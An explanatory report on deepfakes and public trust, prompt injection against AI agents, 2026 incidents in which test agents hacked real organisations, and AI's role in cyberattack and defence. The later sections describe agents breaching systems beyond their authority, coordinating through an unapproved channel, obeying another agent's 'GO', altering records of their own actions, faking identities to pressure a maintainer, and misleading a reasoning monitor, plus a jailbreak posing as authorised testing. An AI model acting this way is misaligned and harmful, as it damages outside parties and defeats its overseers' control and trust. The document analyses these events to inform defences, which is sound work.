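Two surveys show little sign that trust in the media has fallen faster since deepfakes appeared, although a faster fall might be expected if deepfakes had caused widespread distrust. In the best-known American series, Gallup found that 72 per cent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, 32 per cent in 2016 and 28 per cent in 2025. Nearly all of the fall came before the word "deepfake" appeared in late 2017. Across several dozen countries, the Reuters Institute found that overall trust in news stayed at 40 per cent in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the years in which AI image and voice tools spread to the public.

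These figures make a sudden collapse unlikely, but they don't rule out an effect from deepfakes, since trust might have recovered without them. Trust also changes for other reasons, including elections, the pandemic and politicians' attacks on the press. Measured trust varies between samples too. Among participants in Schiff and colleagues' experiments who saw no claim of misinformation, 28 per cent said they trusted the media in February 2021, 33 per cent that spring and 23 per cent in late 2022.

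The surveys also measure trust in news organisations, which is not the same as trust in recordings. One could fall while the other rises, since someone who no longer believes clips from strangers may rely more on a newspaper that checks them. Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) cites a Pew survey from September 2025 in which more than half of Americans were not confident that they could detect AI-generated content. They were probably right to doubt their ability, given how poorly people do in detection tests, but that doubt does not amount to distrust of genuine recordings.

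A better survey would show a new sample of people a similar mix of genuine and fake material every year, without telling them that it was a test of fakes. If belief in both fell equally, people would be growing more suspicious but no better at telling real from fake, whereas if belief in the fakes fell faster, they would be adapting. The detection tests cannot replace such a survey, because participants knew that they were looking for fakes and there are no comparable results from ten years ago.

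### Denials in court and in public

In a court case, a false claim of fakery can help the person who makes it even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. The prosecution may then have to pay for experts, the trial may take longer, and the judges may give the video less weight than it deserves. Experiments on belief would not measure the added time and expense.

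American courts have not been very receptive so far to claims that recordings could be deepfakes. Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about the safety of self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes, according to the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*. In 2023 the judge rejected that argument, which would have let any famous person disown any recording, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the remarks under oath. Two men tried for their part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol also suggested that videos of them might be fake, and the courts convicted both.

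These few cases are the ones that attracted attention. A prosecutor who dropped a case because authenticating a video would cost too much would probably not make the news. One possible remedy is to require a party who calls a recording fake to offer some evidence before the other side has to prove it is genuine. An advisory committee to the US federal courts drafted a rule like this but decided in 2025 to hold it in reserve.

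When someone claims that genuine footage is fake, journalists often check with the people involved. In September 2025 a video appeared to show someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. Few politicians have so openly described the liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. Trump's denial failed because his staff had already confirmed the video, and reporters would have found it harder to rebut if the only witness had been an anonymous person with a phone.

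The most serious case comes from Gabon, where a video showed the president in good health after a long absence through illness. Opponents called it a deepfake, and according to Schiff and colleagues, the allegation helped spur an attempted military coup. The allegation could have this effect without anyone making a deepfake. It exploited the same doubt as the liar's dividend, but it came from the president's opponents rather than from a guilty person trying to escape blame.

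Politicians dismissed evidence as fake before they could blame AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister called images of police violence in Catalonia "fake photos", and an American mayor called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had authenticated them. Deepfakes have given politicians a more plausible excuse, but it isn't clear how many more of them now escape blame.

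### The sceptical case

The communication researcher Felix Simon and the cognitive scientists Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that the fear of deepfakes is largely misplaced. They think the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. In their view, cheaper fakes would have little effect because people who want to believe the worst of a politician already have more material than they can read, and most other people see little misinformation and are hard to persuade.

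The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion after examining 78 election deepfakes from 2024. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones without AI at little extra cost. Simple edits can be very effective. In 2018 a video that seemed to show a child being snatched in the street spread through India on WhatsApp, and the mob violence that followed killed at least nine people. The footage came from a Pakistani safety campaign, and someone had cut the ending, in which an actor holds up a sign telling parents to look after their children.

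Sceptics can also point out that trust was falling long before deepfakes arrived, and that earlier predictions failed. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that officials and technology companies prepared for an "AI apocalypse" in the 2024 elections that did not come. A robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary had limited impact. The academic literature also has a weakness, since the evidence review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* notes a large amount of work that speculates about the harms.

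### What the 2026 elections add

The American midterm elections in November 2026 were a much bigger test, because campaigns used AI far more. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending on such ads was more than 3,000 times higher than in 2024. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) cites an earlier count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which had found 220 of these ads by October and thought its total was almost certainly too low.

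Before the vote, strategists and experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that the AI-generated ads appeared to be effective. Afterwards, Javaid (2026) concluded the opposite in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. One of the most deepfaked candidates, the Democrat James Talarico, won his Senate race in Texas. His opponent, Ken Paxton, had run an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico delivered remarks the real Talarico had made, with some wording changed and some context missing.

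This supports the sceptics, but less than it may seem to. Republican-affiliated groups made 90 per cent of the AI-generated ads, and Democrats outperformed their polling and won both chambers of Congress. If the ads moved a few votes towards Republicans, a swing of that size could easily have hidden the effect, and Talarico might have won by more without them.

The rumours of election fraud are better evidence that demand matters. Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes thousands of accounts that cited power cuts and faulty machines at polling places as signs of fraud, and then supposedly implausible vote totals. The power cuts and machine faults were real, but people drew false conclusions from them. The rumours faded after Trump said he was willing to accept the results, and his later posts casting doubt on voting machines did not revive them on the same scale. A trusted leader's statement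 seems to have done more to quiet the rumours than any deepfake detector could have, and the rumours did not need deepfakes to spread.

Other parts of the sceptical case are weaker now. A fact-checker at PolitiFact told Capital News Service that AI was not the main source of misinformation in 2024, partly because AI-generated content generally didn't look real enough, but content from the best generators now does. Someone can also expose a simple edit by finding the original footage and showing what is missing, as with the Pakistani safety film, but a deepfake made from scratch has no original to find.

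The sceptics mostly address a different question, whether fakes change what people believe or how they vote. They argue that fakes rarely do, and the midterms fit that view. But Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that he worries less about people falling for fakes than about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake. The AI ads hardly tested this, since campaigns used them to attack opponents, not to deny genuine recordings. Election officials worried more broadly that AI-generated content would undermine public trust in elections, according to survey data that Lia Merivaki of Washington State University presented at a meeting just before the vote (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). The survey data cover officials, so they are not evidence of what voters think.

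A voter who wants to check a disputed recording still has few good options. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the popular chatbots the Brennan Center tested in 2026 could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Only 8 per cent of American adults told Pew they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, so few voters can have been misled this way. But if a genuine recording emerged the night before a vote and the candidate called it fake, many voters would have to decide before anyone had checked it.

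## What new weaknesses do AI agents bring into the systems that use them?

Many organisations now let AI agents read their email, edit their code and use their accounts. Outsiders can exploit this access by leaving instructions where an agent will find them. A single planted sentence may be enough to do damage, because an agent can read it and act on it before any person has looked, whereas a fake recording has to fool a person first. Agents also sometimes exceed their authority when nobody is attacking, because doing so helps them finish a task.

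### From answering to acting

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to summarise messages from suppliers. An employee pastes in an email, reads the summary and decides what to do. If the email contains text written to trick the chatbot, the worst likely result is a misleading summary.

An agent doing the same job opens the inbox itself, so anyone who knows the address can send it text. It also has credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, that let it change records in the company's accounting system. A thief could send an email claiming that a supplier has changed banks and telling the agent to update the account number. The next payment could then go to the thief before any employee has read the email.

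According to a rule of thumb the programmer Simon Willison offered in 2025, an agent can leak secrets if it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and has some way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, though an agent could still delete or alter records. Microsoft's Copilot assistant had all three, and security researchers showed that same year that a single email could make it disclose a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

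Secrets can also leak without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's stored settings instead and exposed live passwords. A human reviewer would probably have asked a colleague where the file was. The story seems to come from a security vendor, and we can't tell from one anecdote how common such leaks are.

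### Why prompt injection works

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, to make it act against its user. The supplier's email above is an example. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence, with markers to show where the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the email each begin. Developers train models to give the rules and the request priority over the email, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces, so an unusual or persuasive passage can sometimes override it.

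Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed for this reason, and advised organisations to limit the damage it can do.

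Users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps on a web page for installing a program, so a rule to ignore all such instructions would not help much. The agent has to work out which steps serve the user, and an attacker can write a harmful step that looks like the others.

### How often it succeeds

The success rate of attacks on AI agents depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, published tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, but a new one that testers developed against this model worked 81 per cent of the time. Across five malicious goals, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent.

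Developers now publish similar figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. The table comes from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The first three rows use the same test, so readers can compare companies, although Anthropic chose the test.

| Agent | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63.0% after 100 |
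| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% after 10, 87.8% after 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% after 10, 92.0% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen (February 2026) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |

Extra safeguards lowered the last figure to 57.1 per cent. When the same model worked only on code in a restricted setting, none of 200 attempts succeeded. An agent's task and the material it reads therefore seem to matter as much as the model it uses. All these models are now out of date, and newer ones may resist better.

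Even a small success rate is a problem when attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Repeated attempts on one agent are not fully independent, though. At 4.7 per cent per attempt, the formula predicts a success rate of 38 per cent after 10 attempts and 99 per cent after 100, while the measured rates for Opus 4.5 were 34 and 63 per cent. Nearly every attack evidently failed on some of the test's tasks. A real organisation might also notice the failed attempts and block the sender. The formula therefore overstates the risk to a single well-monitored agent. But an attacker who sends one message to 100,000 agents doesn't need to compromise any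 particular one, and a 1 per cent success rate would compromise about 1,000 of them.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had taken unauthorised actions against outside systems, although no outsider had tricked them into it. The agents were working on cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions.

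The OpenAI case was the largest. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have had no internet access reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The Decoder reports that credentials on four other platforms were compromised, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

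*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents shared information through an unapproved channel between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

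More cases emerged in the autumn. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June. One was a Medicare data portal, though *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not reach individual medical records. The government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. On 2 October, OpenAI disclosed a breach of another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

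Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes unauthorised access to three organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, one of which belonged to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

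AISI's agents targeted people as well as computers. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

These counts suggest very different rates of overstepping by agents. Anthropic's first count works out to one run in 23,500, while nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, involved out-of-scope actions. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained it, across several models and many kinds of exercise. Neither figure estimates the risk in an office, where agents are not instructed to break into systems.

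Other testers' experience also varies. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no agents hacking third parties. But in October, agents in another company's evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

### What the developers gave as causes

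OpenAI's main explanation is that its agents were trying to cheat. Training had sometimes rewarded them for finding answers by unintended routes, and they rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The exercise had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy an extra check they had read about online, which wasn't part of OpenAI's version of the exercise.

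The agents also took orders from one another. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and it paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as permission and carried on. This resembles prompt injection, since the agent accepted an instruction from a source with no authority to give it. An organisation that runs many agents therefore has to worry about the messages they send each other as well as emails from strangers. Some agents refused to take part.

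In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because the models had been told they had no internet access and a configuration error had left it open. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, for pursuing the task recklessly and for reasoning in a biased way about whether the targets were real. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

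The causes AISI lists include a task description that wrongly made some exercises look unsolvable and the lack of an explicit ban on targeting people. AISI says these don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents overstepped in some runs even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

Newer models take severely harmful actions less often in reconstructions of these events. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took such an action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models improved. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be quicker to recognise a test, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real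 work.

### Defences, their costs and the evidence for them

Some defences try to make the model resist bad instructions, through training or filters, but they have a poor record against determined attackers. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most had reported attack success rates near zero. Security specialists therefore focus more on limiting what an agent can do when it goes wrong.

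**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that reads supplier emails might be allowed to propose a change of bank details but not to make one. These limits also make agents less useful. An email assistant that can't read private messages or send replies can do little of what people buy it for.

Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich measured this trade-off in 2025 with a design called CaMeL. One model plans the task and has no access to untrusted text. Another processes the untrusted text but can't use any tools, and conventional software checks where each piece of data may go. The design completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent, and it guarantees that certain attacks fail. The loss is modest, but someone has to write the rules about where data may go, which is easier for a test with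 fixed tasks than for a real office.

The 2026 incidents offer mixed evidence on restricting access. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be cut off, but they got out through previously unknown flaws. Isolation helps a great deal, but an organisation shouldn't depend on a single barrier.

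**Separate identities** give each agent its own account instead of an employee's. Investigators can then tell what the agent did from what the employee did, and the company can disable the agent without locking the employee out. A credential that expires after one task is also less useful to a thief or to another agent. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and made internal services verify each other's identity. Separate identities require more administration, and more tasks fail for lack of a permission. The evidence for them is mostly reasoning and long experience with human accounts, since none of the three disclosures includes a test of how much they help with agents.

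**Human approval** clearly worked in AISI's test when the maintainer rejected the malicious code, but AISI warns that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert. Approving requests also takes up much of the time an agent saves, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most are probably harmless, but a reviewer who nearly always says yes may miss the one that isn't. Anthropic also found that its own specialist reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

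Agents can save people's attention by asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo, such as a payment or a message to an outsider. Restricting an agent's access also helps. Anthropic found in 2025 that confining its coding agent to a limited workspace cut permission requests by 84 per cent.

Logging is fairly cheap, but it only helps if somebody reads the logs. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January and went unnoticed until August. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. AISI did better. An alert about unusual network traffic led its staff to the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and they stopped every run within an hour. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*,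 recommends logs that agents can't tamper with, which is sensible because some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions, though investigators did not see them change the main transcripts.

Automated monitors can read logs as an agent works and block dangerous steps. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate test, the tendency of OpenAI's model to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

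These results are encouraging but probably too favorable, because the developers ran the tests themselves and already knew what to look for. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Monitors that judge a model's actions are harder to mislead with such reasoning.

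Putting these defences in place quickly diverted staff and interrupted training. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and paused some of its training for several weeks after the July disclosures. In late August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Most companies that use agents have far fewer people to do this work, though they also have far less to secure.

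### Are these ordinary security failures?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. On this view, the failures are familiar and have known remedies, and much of the evidence fits. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that should have been closed, and got into real companies through weak passwords and other basic flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that people had left exposed online. AISI concludes that standard cyber hygiene is still the most effective response.

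Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, interprets the same events differently. Agents from more than one developer took routes their operators had not authorised, and he points out that the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this and still can't. Prompt injection is also hard to treat as an ordinary security problem, because the fix that worked for databases isn't available for language models.

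Mitchell seems right about how to limit the damage. Closed connections, narrow permissions and careful reviewers help whether an agent misbehaves because of a planted email, a badly written task or a flaw in its training. But conventional security assumes that a trusted employee with a password will mostly use it as intended, and companies can't yet assume that of an agent. To get this protection, a firm has to treat its agent more like an outside contractor of unknown reliability and accept that the agent will do less.

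## Do AI agents help attackers more than defenders?

Criminals and spies can tell their own AI agents to break into a system, without having to trick someone else's. Defenders can use the same kind of agent to find flaws in their own software and fix them. So far attackers seem to have gained more, mainly because they can exploit a flaw immediately, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it.

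### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder first picks a target and looks for a way in, such as out-of-date software or a password that someone has left online. If the way in is a software flaw, the intruder needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a computer do something its owner didn't intend. Once inside, the intruder collects more passwords and moves from machine to machine until finding one that holds valuable data. Finally, the intruder steals the data, or encrypts it and demands a ransom.

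AI speeds up the search for weaknesses and the writing of exploits the most. Both take many attempts, and success is obvious, so an agent can keep trying without supervision. Exploit writing used to depend on a few specialists. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) say that a shortage of these specialists was historically the main bottleneck in attacks on recently repaired flaws.

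AI also helps intruders who are already inside a network. Anthropic studied misuse of its models and found growth concentrated among users who wanted help with some of the most harmful activities, including stealing passwords and moving between machines. The company concluded that managing every stage of an intrusion is no longer limited to the most skilled attackers. However, it can only count the misuse it catches on its own service.

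Other stages of an attack still slow attackers down. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI used a model to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it. A criminal with that page would still have to get people to visit it. Attackers also have to avoid detection, and a ransomware gang has to negotiate with its victims and launder the money. An agent can draft the ransom note, but it can't rapidly test a money-laundering scheme by trial and error.

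### What models can do in tests

In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs. The finalists' systems together found 54 of them and repaired 43. Later that year, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had come 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93 per cent of the human entrants.

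These results now look modest. To track progress, AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months.

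AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year rather than almost threefold. METR's results for software tasks in general imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then beat both of AISI's trends. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

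AISI could no longer measure Mythos Preview properly because the model completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt. The 4.7-month figure is imprecise, since six tasks are few and most of the completion times AISI used were experts' estimates. But AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which made the models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on tasks AISI rated expert-level, which no model could complete before April 2025.

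A short puzzle is easier than a real intrusion, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts, and a harder range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with a foothold inside.

AISI then built tougher ranges, but AI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy, by December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and the speed of progress surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*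 (2026). However, Zero Energy is a simulation, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers get.

Tests on real software and hardware also show a large improvement, but from a lower base. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent with Sol to 63 per cent with Astra, on medium ones from 15 to 30, and on hard ones from 17 to 39. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are evidently only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

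Safeguards reduce the help attackers can get from the public version of a model. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to persuade it to do forbidden hacking tasks, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. About one attempt in 12 still worked, so an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed.

### What attackers have done with them

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese government had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. The group disguised the work by telling Claude it was authorised security testing and splitting it into steps that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

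Outside security researchers had doubts about Anthropic's account. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would have let other companies check it or look for the same intruders. It also first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The agent was unreliable, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret it had found.

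The 80 to 90 per cent figure describes the AI's share of the work, which is different from how much the attackers depended on it. People did the smaller share, but it included choosing the targets and deciding which stolen data was worth having. The figure is believable as a measure of labour saved, but it doesn't show whether the group could have carried out the same campaign more slowly without Claude.

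Evidence from 2026 comes from more sources. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a ransomware operation discovered through the attackers' own exposed systems. Affiliates, criminals who deploy a gang's ransomware in return for a share of the takings, used AI agents to exploit equipment at the edge of victims' networks and to steal data, and a person approved the agents' steps. The operation targeted an estimated 62 organisations, though not all of them were necessarily breached. This is better evidence than a developer's summary because it comes from the attackers' machines.

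Artex attracted more attention than any other tool in the autumn. It is an agent framework for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that someone apparently used Artex in October to compromise the European Commission. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named five similar tools and said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attacks were cheap largely because attackers could combine these free tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

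The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers used were new. The agents found forgotten keys, unprotected connections and similar flaws that a patient person could have found, but they searched more thoroughly than people do and kept going all night. They were also noisy, so a company that monitors its network has a good chance of spotting them. The agency warned that later tools might be stealthier.

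It is harder to say whether attacks have become more common overall. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials said in early November that the surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, they announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements could be true. Some attackers may have switched to AI tools for attacks they would have made anyway, and the officials' data may have stopped before the autumn. A rise in AI-assisted attacks therefore does not by itself show that harm has increased.

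### What happened in Black October

In October 2026, companies and governments disclosed an unusual number of serious flaws and break-ins, and security experts named the month "Black October". The most alarming disclosure was of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. An attacker could use them to take over the computer that hosted a site.

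There is good evidence that AI found the flaws. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups identified them using GPT-5.6 Sol. Dan Lorenc, whose company helped test the repairs, said his team had heard only that something was coming in PHP. That night they found the same problem by, in effect, asking a frontier model for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. According to Mowshowitz, someone had noticed the bug in 2024, 12 years after it entered the code, but it had not seemed important. AI's contribution may have been to recognise how dangerous it was.

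The maintainers planned to publish the fix on 21 October, but details leaked more than six hours early. Amazon later reported that attacks had occurred as early as 17 October. Many site owners shut down or restricted their sites while they waited. The Internet Archive was attacked and went offline. Its staff used Claude to write patches for their older versions of PHP, tested them with simulated attacks, and had the site running again within a day.

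Attacks continued after the fix was released. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reports that on 26 October CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaws to its list of those under active attack, five days after saying it knew of no such attacks. It gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems.

We know much less about whether AI helped the people who attacked PHP sites. The 17 October attackers might have found the flaw with a model, heard about it from someone who knew the secret, or come across the 2024 discovery. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), experts said that new models were behind the wave of attacks and that hackers were turning into "AI agent babysitters". Their account fits the ransomware case, but it describes a general trend and doesn't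 establish whether the PHP attackers used AI.

The name also covers events with little in common. According to Lake, some of the month's incidents came from human error. In another, Anthropic first said that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach voting data in Georgia, but later confirmed that the data was on a public site. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suffered a major security incident. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies were losing money to hackers long before AI agents existed, so attacks on them are a poor guide to whether AI is causing new harm.

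The known harm was serious but well short of a disaster. Websites went offline for hours, the European Commission was breached, and security staff worked through the night. Mowshowitz compares the PHP episode to the year 2000 bug, which might have done great damage if programmers hadn't prepared for it. He may be right, but it is hard to distinguish a disaster that people prevented from one that would never have happened. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that cyberattack responders were under strain. Lambert takes that as a sign that the system is working, which is true as long as the responders can sustain the effort.

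### How defenders use the same models

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's main attempt to help defenders. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April, it gave only selected companies and software maintainers access, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is the clearest example of what early access can do. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in an initial search with Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

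Some of these bugs would not have let an attacker in on their own. A browser runs a web page's code in a sandbox, a confined area with no access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that some of the bugs were ways out of the sandbox, which an attacker could use only after taking control inside it by some other means. But such escapes are notoriously hard to find with older automated methods, so removing many of them at once still helps defenders.

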